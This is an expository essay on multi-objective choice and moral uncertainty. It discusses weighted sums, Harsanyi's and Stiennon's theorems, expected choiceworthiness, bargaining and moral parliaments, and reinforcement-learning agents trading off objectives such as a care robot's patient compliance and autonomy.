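The answer also depends on how the agent responds to the objection that it is double counting. If it is averse only to uncertainty about the weights, it treats the coin as an ordinary gamble. It averages the total over the toss before applying the logarithm, gets 1.61, and should prefer the coin to C. If it is averse to any uncertainty about the total, it applies the logarithm to each outcome before averaging. It then prefers C even when it knows the weights, as long as $w$ is below 0.2 or above 0.8. At $w = 0.9$, for example, the coin yields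 a total of 9 or 1, with an average logarithm of 1.10. The person whose priorities are unknown might also be averse to any uncertainty about the total, in which case the argument for judging beforehand no longer applies.

Economists have a parallel debate about fairness between people. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare two policies. The first gives one person 9 and the other 81, and the second gives one person 25 and the other 64, with a fair coin deciding who gets which amount. Each person expects 45 from the first policy and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first before the toss. But if society scores each result by adding the square roots of the two amounts, the second policy always scores higher, 13 to 12.

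They also describe a compromise by Gajdos and Maurin that blends the verdicts from before and after the toss. If we apply this to lowest totals, the coin beats C only when the verdict from before the toss gets more than 80% of the weight. Mongin and Pivato report Marc Fleurbaey's objection that such a blend can have the faults of both approaches. It may recommend an option that is worse however the coin lands, or one that everyone expects to be worse.

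### Choosing more than once

If the agent chooses twice from the same menu, choosing C both times yields (8, 8) in total, while choosing A and then B yields (10, 10). No toss is involved, so the second total is better under every weighting, no matter when the agent judges it. Splitting a single choice between A and B can also beat C. If a delivery company can handle half its orders by A's method and half by B's, and the scores scale with the number of orders, it gets (5, 5) for certain, compared with (4, 4) from C.

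Without lotteries, the best guarantee over an odd number of choices still uses C exactly once. With three choices, it comes from taking A, B and C once each, for (14, 14). Taking A twice and B once yields (20, 10), which guarantees only 10, and taking C three times yields (12, 12). The combination (14, 14) is unsupported, since at equal weights it is worth 14 and (20, 10) is worth 15. As the number of choices grows, C's share of them shrinks towards zero.

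The agent must also be fairly sure that the second choice will come. Suppose it takes A first and then gets a chance to take B with probability $r$. Its expected vector is $(10, 10r)$, which guarantees $10r$. Taking C each time guarantees $4+4r$, so starting with A is better only if $r$ is above two thirds. An agent that judges only the final result, and counts the case where no second chance comes, would still start with C.

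Most importantly, the scores have to add up across occasions. An expedition that cannot store food or water will not survive a fortnight with only food one week and only water the next. It needs some of both each week, so C is the best choice both times. Similarly, choosing A for one person and B for another gives a total of (10, 10), but each person gets a lopsided result, much as they would from the coin.

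The same considerations appear in advice on designing artificial agents. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports the survey's recommendation that the designer score the average result if the agent will use a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and score each result separately if the agent will use the policy only a few times or the returns do not accumulate. *It's a matter of timescale* gives the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment once and has little interest in the average patient's outcome. Mixing does not help such a patient, so options like C can still be worth finding. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes this point about policies that do not randomise, for users who have a non-linear utility function and care about each outcome.

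Sometimes an agent should care about both single results and long-run averages. *It's a matter of timescale* considers three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years can each do harm. The paper scores schedules with S-shaped functions, under which extra exposure is most harmful near a threshold.

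Scoring each month separately produced a rota that kept every worker's monthly dose near the threshold, though daily doses sometimes exceeded the limit. Scoring the long-run average protected two workers but left the least experienced one unprotected, so scoring averages does not always lead to balance. Scoring each day separately left the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. A combined score left the least experienced worker unprotected even more often. According to the paper, this suggests that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The experiment used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the criteria may not explain every difference between the schedules.

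### Two theorems about linear weightings

An agent that can mix and repeat its choices has a reason to plan them together. *A fungibility theorem*, a post by Nisan Stiennon on the forum LessWrong, uses this to argue that people with several values should maximise a weighted sum of them. Stiennon credits the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong.

The theorem is about policies that cover the agent's whole future. It assumes that the agent can choose a policy today and commit to it, and it ignores the difficulty of working out which policy is best. The agent has a list of values, such as its own welfare and the survival of civilisation, and can measure each one with a number. If only one value is at stake, it wants to maximise the expected amount of that value. It can choose between any two policies at random, and the random choice counts as another policy. The conclusion is that if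 a policy is Pareto-optimal in its expected values, it maximises

$$c_1\,\mathbb{E}[v_1] + \dots + c_n\,\mathbb{E}[v_n]$$

for some non-negative constants $c_1, \dots, c_n$, where $v_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th value. The proof is the argument about separating regions from the start of this section, applied to whole policies.

The premise about randomising requires that none of the values depends on the act of randomising itself. In an example by the economist Peter Diamond, society can give a benefit to one person for certain or toss a coin to decide which of two people gets it. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives the second person a "fair shake". The two policies score the same when both people are weighted equally, so Diamond's preference attaches value to the procedure. Stiennon excludes such preferences by assuming that the agent's values don't depend on its source of randomness.

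The premise about single values is stricter than it looks. A commenter on the post imagined someone who needs both food and water, and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin to choose between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 of water gives an expected 500 of each, but the person soon dies of hunger or thirst. Stiennon replied that the premise fails here. Someone with 3 units of water would prefer 3 units of food to an even chance of 7 or none, even though the gamble averages 3.5.

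The commenter then supposed that survival time is the amount of food multiplied by the amount of water. With a fixed amount of water, this person does want to maximise expected food. Stiennon answered that the premise must also hold when the amount of water is uncertain and only its average is fixed. Suppose the agent must choose between the coin between A and B and an option that yields (4.9, 5) for certain. Both have an expected score of 5 on the second objective, so the premise requires the agent to prefer the coin because its expected score on the first is 0.1 higher. Anyone who would choose C over the coin will surely reject the coin here too. The premise therefore assumes that we should judge lotteries by their expected scores, which defenders of C dispute.

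*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, published in 1955, reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions about the agent's whole ranking of lotteries. It concerns an observer who ranks policies for a society. As Mongin and Pivato present it, the theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries, and the observer's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in the society is, and prefers one if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. The observer must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. If we treat each objective as a person, the theorem applies to a single agent.

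| | Harsanyi's theorem | The fungibility theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Each person or value | Satisfies the expected utility axioms | The agent wants more of it in expectation, other things equal |
| The agent as a whole | Satisfies the same axioms | Chooses a Pareto-optimal policy |
| Conclusion | One set of weights ranks every lottery | Some set of weights ranks the chosen policy first |

Harsanyi's premises imply that an agent can't rank C above both A and B. If it did, the expected utility axioms would require it to rank C above a coin toss between A and B. But the coin toss has a higher expected score than C on each objective, so the agent must also rank the toss above C, which is a contradiction. An agent that ranks C first therefore has to reject one of the premises. If it judges lotteries by their outcomes after the toss, it rejects the rule that an option with a higher expected score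 on every objective is better overall. If it follows maximin and prefers the coin toss to C, it rejects the expected utility axioms.

The theorem applies less reliably to groups of people than to a single agent. Mongin and Pivato explain that if people have different utilities and assign different probabilities to events, the premises generally cannot all hold. Critch's robot had to change its weights over time because Alice and Bob disagreed in this way. A single agent evaluates all its objectives using the same beliefs, so the problem does not arise. Neither theorem specifies what the weights should be.

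### Different weights for different menus

The fungibility theorem applies to one set of policies at a time. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai objected that a rule can choose a Pareto-optimal option from every menu and still not match any single weighted sum, because different menus can require different weights. Dai was thinking of bargaining rules, but maximin with lotteries is also an example. On the basic menu it picks the fair coin, which is best only under weights of (0.5, 0.5). On the menu where A has improved to (30, 0), it picks a lottery that is best only under weights of (0.25, 0.75).

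Stiennon replied that the agent should assign probabilities to the menus it might face and evaluate its rule across all of them. Suppose the two menus are equally likely. Maximin gives (5, 5) on one and (7.5, 7.5) on the other, for an average of (6.25, 6.25). The agent could instead plan to take B from the basic menu and toss a fair coin between (30, 0) and B on the other.

| Plan | Basic menu | Menu with (30, 0) | Average |
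|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on each menu | (5, 5) | (7.5, 7.5) | (6.25, 6.25) |
| One plan for both menus | (0, 10) | (15, 5) | (7.5, 7.5) |

The joint plan is better on both objectives because it gets its points on the first objective from the menu where they are plentiful. Every choice it makes is also best or tied for best under a single weighting, (0.25, 0.75). A prior over menus therefore restores one linear weighting.

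Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome and satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Applied to menus, linearity means that the agent gets the same expected scores whether it plans before or after learning which menu it faces. Maximin fails this condition, since planning early raises its guarantee from 6.25 to 7.5. Myerson also considered a looser condition, under which planning early may help but never hurts. Together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, this looser condition permits egalitarian rules as well as utilitarian ones.

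Stiennon's reply has the same weakness as the case for the coin. An agent that follows the joint plan and then faces the basic menu must take B, which guarantees nothing. For someone who judges each result separately, what might have happened on the other menu does not make up for that.

Dai answered that the weights still depend on the prior. If the menu with (30, 0) has a probability below 25%, the joint plan with the best guarantee is consistent with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Above 25%, it is consistent with (0.25, 0.75). So two agents with the same values and rule would need different weights if they expected different menus. Stiennon later conceded, in an addition to the post, that a person's beliefs affect which weighted sums improve on their present policy, and that it isn't clear whether they should use their current beliefs or the ones they started with.

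Dai also questioned whether the weights are useful. In the example, we found the weights by working out which plan had the best guarantee. An agent that has done this already knows what to do, so programming it to maximise the weighted sum only repeats the work. Stiennon accepted that a policy can maximise a weighted sum without the agent calculating one. The weights would be more useful to an agent that could find them another way, such as from evidence about how much each objective matters, because it could then apply them to menus it had not planned for.

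## Uncertainty between moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is correct can also base weights on how confident they are in each theory. For example, they may be torn between utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much welfare they produce, and deontology, which judges them largely by whether they break rules, such as the rule against killing. Their confidence in each theory does not depend on which options are available, unlike the weights that maximin produced for each menu.

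The problem fits the terms used so far if we treat each theory as an objective. An option's score on that objective is its *choiceworthiness*, which is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if the theory is correct. The weight on theory $i$ is the product of two numbers. The first is the agent's *credence* $p_i$, its degree of confidence in the theory. The second is an exchange rate $k_i$, which converts a point on that theory's scale into a unit common to all the theories. If $u_i(x)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $x$ according to theory $i$, the total is

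$$p_1 k_1 u_1(x) + \dots + p_n k_n u_n(x).$$

This is the option's *expected choiceworthiness*. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever it can calculate it. The products $p_i k_i$ are fixed numbers, so the rule ranks options by a weighted sum.

Uncertainty about the exchange rates does not change this. Suppose the agent finds two theories equally credible, and a point on the second is equally likely to be worth one point or three points on the first. The average rate is two, so the weights are 0.5 and 1, and A, B and C get 5, 10 and 6. B wins. (The average depends on which theory supplies the unit, which is the two-envelope problem again.)

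If a point is worth the same on both theories, A and B tie at 5 and C gets 4. C loses whatever the credences and exchange rates are, because no weighting ranks it first. Newberry and Ord (2021) make the same point in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using a graph with one theory on each axis. They add that even a compromise beyond the line from A to B wins only for a narrow range of weights. The range is wider for better compromises. D (6, 6) wins only if the weight on the first theory is between 0.4 and 0.6, but an option at (9, 9) would win anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

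### The case for expected choiceworthiness

The simplest rival is to follow the theory one finds most credible. This rule cannot select C or D, because neither theory ranks either option first.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the rule, they should kill. They then learn that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, both of which recommend killing, and they divide their credence equally between them. The theory that forbids killing is now the most credible, at 40% against 30% for each version of utilitarianism, so under the rule they should not kill, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

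Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one only if the agent is certain of never facing a choice on which the theories differ. But most theories come in many versions that differ in some rare case. Someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. They would then have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism condemned the act it required.

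Choosing the option most likely to be permissible solves the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. In an example from the book, Susan can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both, so it has no chance of being permissible, yet it seems the sensible choice. The case has the same structure as Jackson's doctor example. It supports compromises like D, which come close to the best score on both theories, but C is six points short on each.

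The main positive argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. Expected utility is the standard rule for factual uncertainty, whatever the facts are about, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to make an exception for morality. The argument applies even if moral theories are necessarily true or necessarily false. The claim that the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also necessarily true or necessarily false, yet someone who has not worked out the digit should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

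They also describe a woman who is certain that she should not eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

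These arguments support treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but they don't establish how to treat either. MacAskill and colleagues say they are "perfectly open" to a rule like Buchak's, provided it is also correct for uncertainty about facts. With the function $r(p) = p^2$ used earlier, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 2.5, so an agent that followed Buchak's theory for both kinds of uncertainty would choose C. The analogy counts against C only if people should be risk-neutral in ordinary gambles.

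### Small credences and enormous stakes

A theory can have a large weight even when the agent hardly believes it. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in the first theory and 1% in the second, but a point on the second is worth 1,000 points on the first. B's expected choiceworthiness is 0.01 × 1,000 × 10 = 100 and A's is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the agent chooses B, even though it is almost sure that the theory favoring B is false. Critics call this *fanaticism*.

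*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who can either save a child from malaria or fund a group that converts people to a religion. The donor thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. The donor may therefore maximize expected choiceworthiness by funding the conversions.

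Some examples of fanaticism are not specific to this rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them, because there are about $10^{19}$ of them. Her doubt is mostly about a factual question, whether insects are sentient. A different rule for moral uncertainty would not help her if she still used ordinary expected value for factual uncertainty.

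Ignoring the stakes causes problems too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine, 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only a slight preference for the taste of meat. It seems reasonable for this person to refrain. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that any rule for handling uncertainty has at least one of three faults: tiny probabilities of huge payoffs determine its choices, it rules out some gambles that offer an arbitrarily large gain for a small drop in probability, or its choices between pairs of options can form a cycle.

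An agent could avoid fanaticism by limiting the exchange rates so that no theory with 1% credence ever got most of the weight. This would change the weighted sum, but C would still lose because it loses under every weighted sum.

### Theories with no common unit

The other main objection is that the exchange rates may not exist. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but it is hard to say which theory makes the choice more important. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome called this problem "devastating" for accounts of moral uncertainty and that Parfit called it "fatal". Kaczmarek and colleagues think the problem weakens the analogy with uncertainty about facts. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but no similar unit covers both a theory that only permits or forbids acts and one that only ranks outcomes as better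 or worse.

Sometimes a person's own judgements suggest an exchange rate between moral theories. Peter Singer has argued that refusing to donate to people in extreme poverty is as bad as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues put the amount needed to save a life at about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to keep that sum rather than spend it on even a one-in-ten chance of saving the drowning child. If so, keeping the money when Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as donating it when Singer is wrong. A credence of 10% in Singer's view is then enough to make donating the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues are much less sure of the judgement when the chance is one in a hundred, so a credence below 1% may not be enough. This method relies on both sides agreeing about the drowning child, so it is less useful for theories that share no such case.

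When theories have numerical scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to put them on one scale. The result is again a weighted sum, so it also rejects C. Other theories have no numerical scale. A theory might rank murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than telling the truth, without implying anything about how the two gaps compare. Expected choiceworthiness is then undefined.

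For theories that only rank options, they recommend the *Borda rule*, which gives an option one point for every option it beats under each theory and weights those points by the credence in that theory. On the basic menu with equal credences, A and B each beat two options under one theory and none under the other, while C beats one under each, so all three tie. C and D are interchangeable here because the rule ignores how far apart the scores are.

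Adding a fourth option, (1, 1), breaks this tie. A and B now average 1.5 points each, but C beats two options under each theory and averages 2. The Borda rule therefore selects C, an unsupported option, because of an added option that is worse than C under both theories. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to how one lists the options.

### Bargaining between theories

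Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as if they were people negotiating over what the agent will do. They use a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from a *disagreement point* $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$, which lists what each party gets if the talks fail. The solution is the option with the highest product of gains over that point, with each gain raised to the power of the agent's credence:

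$$(u_1(x)-d_1)^{p_1} \times \dots \times (u_n(x)-d_n)^{p_n}.$$

If the credences are equal, this ranks options the same way as multiplying the gains directly. One possible disagreement point is the worst score available on each theory, which is (0, 0) on the basic menu. This gives the following products.

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
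| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

C therefore beats A and B, but the coin toss beats C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the agent can randomise and that a lottery's value under each theory is its expected score, so in their model C never wins.

The rule needs no exchange rates between theories, because multiplying every score on one theory by ten multiplies every product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. This also makes it harder for a theory to dominate just because its scores are large, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with little credence can still determine the choice for some disagreement points.

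They point out that the rule is a form of risk aversion. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising

$$p_1\log(u_1(x)-d_1) + \dots + p_n\log(u_n(x)-d_n),$$

the average logarithm of the gains. This is the logarithmic rule from the discussion of risk aversion about the weights, applied to an agent that thinks only one objective matters but does not know which. Like that rule, it depends on where zero is, and here the disagreement point sets the zero.

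If the agent cannot randomise, the rule can give too much influence to a theory that the agent barely believes. Suppose the agent's credence in the first theory is 99%. A still offers no gain under the second theory, so A's product is still zero and the rule selects C. Allowing lotteries solves this problem, because the agent then takes A with a probability of 99% and B otherwise.

The outcome depends heavily on the choice of disagreement point. Another candidate is the result of picking a theory at random, in proportion to the credences, and doing what it recommends. With equal credences, this gives (5, 5). C is worse than this according to both theories, so it is no longer a possible agreement, even if the agent cannot randomise.

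A disagreement point based on the worst scores can also change when options are added. Adding option E (-20, 15) moves it to (-20, 0), so B's gains become 20 and 10, with a product of 200, while C's become 24 and 4, with a product of 96. The agent switches to B, as it did under minimax regret, and still chooses B if lotteries are allowed. Nash's conditions include independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only for a fixed disagreement point.

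Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had hoped that bargaining would explain why many donors divide their money. In their example, James is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under bargaining, he should divide the money in proportion to his credences, but a lottery for the whole sum, with the same proportions as odds, is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be equally happy with the lottery. They suspect that such people either do not think each dollar does the same amount of good or are wrong to prefer splitting.

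Another problem is how to divide up decisions. In one example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund local homeless people or work to prevent human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, -10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (-9, -9) | (-10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as a single decision, bargaining recommends letting two die and working to prevent extinction, which scores (9, 9). If she treats them as two decisions, it recommends a coin toss for each, which averages (0, 0). Expected choiceworthiness leads to (9, 9) either way. Under each theory, the options differ by 19 points in one choice and by only 1 in the other, so adding the points favours the option that gains 19 under one theory and loses 1 under the other.

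The 2019 paper tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of these last two problems. The version published in 2024 calls this comparison an open question.

### Parliaments and lottery tickets

Newberry and Ord develop a related idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates can negotiate and trade votes before deciding what the agent should do.

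In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Under the theory she finds most credible, she should choose the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is the most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They expect the same result from expected choiceworthiness.

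They say that a parliament can also select compromises below the line from A to B, which maximising expected choiceworthiness never can. Whether it does so depends on the voting procedure. They favour *proportional chances voting*, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. To avoid acting on an unpopular option that wins by chance, they suggest that the delegates believe there will be a lottery, while the agent in fact takes the option with the most votes.

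Under this procedure, the parliament would reject C if the delegates care about expected scores. Without a deal, half vote for A and half for B, and each side expects 5 from the lottery. Agreeing on C would give each side only 4. They would agree on D, which would give each side 6. But the delegates reject C because they expect a lottery that never takes place. After they reject it, the agent takes A or B, and one of the theories gets nothing. C would have a better chance if the delegates were averse to risk or knew that no lottery would follow.

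Kaczmarek and colleagues reach the same result with a different argument. They compare moral uncertainty to a market in which each theory gets a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. Representatives of the theories spend their shares as they like and make deals when both sides gain. They offer this comparison as a justification for proportional giving, which they say some large donors already practise.

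They give an example in which the market's recommendation does not maximize expected choiceworthiness. A donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. The expected choiceworthiness is $260 + 0.8d$, where $d$ is the percentage of the money that goes to deworming. It is highest, at 340, when all the money goes to deworming. The market recommends a 60–40 split, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 308.

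For choices that cannot be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket, and the winner decides. In one example, animals are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. Closing one shaft scores (10, 10) on two equally credible theories, closing the other scores (20, 5), and closing neither scores (16, 8). The lottery has expected scores of 15 and 7.5, so both theories' representatives prefer to agree on closing neither. Closing neither lies above the line between the other two options, so it is supported, like D. On the basic menu, the lottery is worth 5 to each side and C is worth only 4, so the representatives don't agree on C.

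The three philosophers disagree about what should happen without a deal. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever option has the highest chance of winning, which on the basic menu means either A or B.

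Parliaments can also make inconsistent choices. Newberry and Ord imagine three equally credible theories that rank three options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, from best to worst. Two thirds of the delegates prefer option 1 to option 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. The parliament could avoid inconsistency by settling every future decision at once, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

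### Attitudes to moral and factual risk

Averaging is less clear-cut when the agent is unsure about both the facts and the correct moral theory. Dietrich and Jabarian illustrate uncertainty about facts with a health agency that does not know whether a vaccine will improve people's welfare. Even if it knew, the agency might be unsure how to judge the result. In *Decision under Normative Uncertainty* (2018), they argue that expected value is only one of four natural rules based on expectations, which differ in how they treat factual and moral risk. Their 2021 article distinguishes *ex-ante*, *ex-post* and hybrid versions of maximising expected value.

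The difference matters if the theories treat risk differently. Suppose a gamble yields (8, 8) or (0, 0) with equal chance, and is worth its average outcome on the first theory but its worst outcome on the second. The agent could find the gamble's value on each theory, 4 and 0, and average them to get 2. Or it could average across the theories for each outcome first, which gives 8 or 0, and then average over the outcomes to get 4. The agent would prefer a sure (3, 3) to the gamble on the first calculation but not on the second. If gambles were worth their average outcome on both theories, the two calculations would agree. Dietrich and Jabarian identify exactly when the different versions coincide.

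The order of averaging makes no difference to C, because the scores of A, B and C are certain. To choose C, the agent has to be averse to risk about which theory is correct. It could take this attitude from the theories. If an even chance of 10 or 0 is no better than a sure 2.5 on both theories, the agent might treat an even chance that A is worth 10 or 0 in the same way, which makes C the best option.

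The earlier double-counting objection applies to this reply if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as they are in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model.

### How rival theories differ from objectives

An option's scores on every objective all count at once, but rival moral theories are more like the colours in the earlier urn, where a single draw decides the bet. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that perhaps only one of the theories is correct. If the first is correct, C is worth 4 and its score on the second doesn't count.

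This weakens the argument for C from balance and strengthens the one from caution. An expedition benefits from having both food and water, but an act doesn't become better by being moderately good according to a false theory as well as a true one, so balance has no value of its own here. The case for caution is stronger than when the agent knows that both objectives matter, because the agent now stands to get everything or nothing from A.

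The linearity premise is also easier to meet when the objectives are the theories' own verdicts, because the correct verdict, once expressed in a common unit, is one of the scores on the list. With objectives like price and speed, the agent could reasonably suspect that the correct way to combine them was not a weighted sum. An agent that believes balance matters in itself can add a theory on which it does. As with the smaller-score rule earlier, C could then win by expected choiceworthiness, but it would be supported on the longer list of theories.

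Some theories cannot supply suitable scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method requires every theory to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which excludes any theory that judges gambles by their worst outcomes. They admit that this is awkward, since a person might give such a theory some credence. Newberry and Ord mention a more severe problem for expected choiceworthiness. If a theory implies that most options cannot be compared, on one interpretation even a tiny credence in it makes every option incomparable with every other.

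Finally, each moral theory is usually meant to be a complete account of what to do. Someone who wants fast deliveries can also care about price, but a utilitarian believes that a rule against lying has no force of its own. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson argue that a person's credences in false moral theories do not affect what that person ought to do. On that view, if one of the two theories is correct, the right choice is whichever of A or B it recommends, even if the agent cannot tell which that is.

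MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Charlie, who is fairly sure that only pleasure matters. He can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but replace his friends and achievements with illusions. They think there is a clear sense in which he should refuse, even if pleasure is all that matters, because the gain is small and he might be wrong.

An agent can also be unsure whether expected choiceworthiness is the right rule. MacAskill and colleagues sketch a hierarchy in which an agent unsure of the rule at one level follows the rule at the next level up, until reaching one that the agent does not doubt. They concede that every such account ends up imposing some rule whether or not the agent believes it, since even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" is a rule that someone might reject.

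### Early experiments with trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested rules for moral uncertainty on artificial agents that learned by trial and error in small grid worlds. They explained that expected choiceworthiness needs no new training method, because the designer can use the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores as the reward. But they doubted that utilitarianism and deontology can be scored on the same scale, so their main experiments compared two voting rules that don't require a shared scale.

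In *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes and its own learning program, which spends them for or against each action. Each vote counts in proportion to the credence in its theory. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing its own votes alone, and the rule is different from Nash bargaining. *Variance voting* allows no tactics, because it normalises the theories' scores by variance, as described earlier, and adds them up in proportion to credence.

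One experiment gave the agent three ways to respond to a runaway trolley.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | -1 | -4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | -2 | -1 |
| Do nothing, so it hits $X$ people | $-X$ | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the compromise. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it, because the theory with more credence could win by putting its whole budget on its preferred action. The compromise sometimes appeared when the programs trained without knowing which theory they would face. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly similar, and more often as $X$ increased.

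This compromise is like option D. If the scores in the table share a scale, diverting the trolley with ten people on the track also has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any credence in utilitarianism between about 11% and 75%. As Ecoffet and Lehman note, variance voting becomes a weighted sum once the variances stabilize. It therefore could not have chosen an unsupported option. The experiment shows that a linear rule can find a good compromise that tactical voting can miss, but it does not test any rule on an option like C.

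The two rules also differed in how they responded to the stakes. In a simpler problem with only two actions, the number of people on the track did not affect the result under Nash voting, because neither theory had a later decision to save votes for. When the agent faced two such problems in a row and did not know how serious the second would be, the theories saved some of their votes if the first was minor. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the result even with a single decision.

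Variance voting had a different weakness, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" action that scored -300 on utilitarianism and -10 on deontology. Neither theory would ever favour this action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing when it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. As with (0, 5) on the basic menu, a dominated option changed the rescaling, this time at the expense of utilitarianism. Adding the doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

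## Artificial agents unsure how to trade off their objectives

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents never had to choose between options like A, B and C. Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that agents serving people need non-linear choice rules, because people care about many things at once. An agent that adds up weighted scores may fail to choose the compromise people would want, whatever weights its designers pick.

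Their example is a care robot with five possible actions, which trade off a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Two of the actions are extremes, and the other three are compromises that no linear weighting of the two objectives would select. The scores in this table are illustrative, but they follow the same pattern.

| Action | Compliance | Autonomy | Selected if the minimum for autonomy is |
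|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | above 0, up to 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | above 2, up to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | above 4, up to 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | above 7, up to 10 |

Actions 1, 3 and 5 have the same scores as A, C and B on the basic menu. The robot takes action 1 if compliance gets more than half the weight and action 5 if it gets less, so raising that weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from leaving the patient alone to overriding the patient entirely.

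A *threshold rule* can select any of the five actions, as the last column shows. It resembles the method described at the start, which keeps one objective above a minimum. The robot first tries to bring autonomy up to a set minimum, ignoring any points beyond it, and then maximises compliance. If no action reaches the minimum, the robot takes the one that comes closest.

The rule is crude near the minimum. With a minimum of 4 for autonomy, the robot would choose action 3 over an action at (9, 3.9), giving up five points of compliance for a tenth of a point of autonomy. Someone also has to choose the minimum, which is as much a judgement about the trade-off as choosing a weight.

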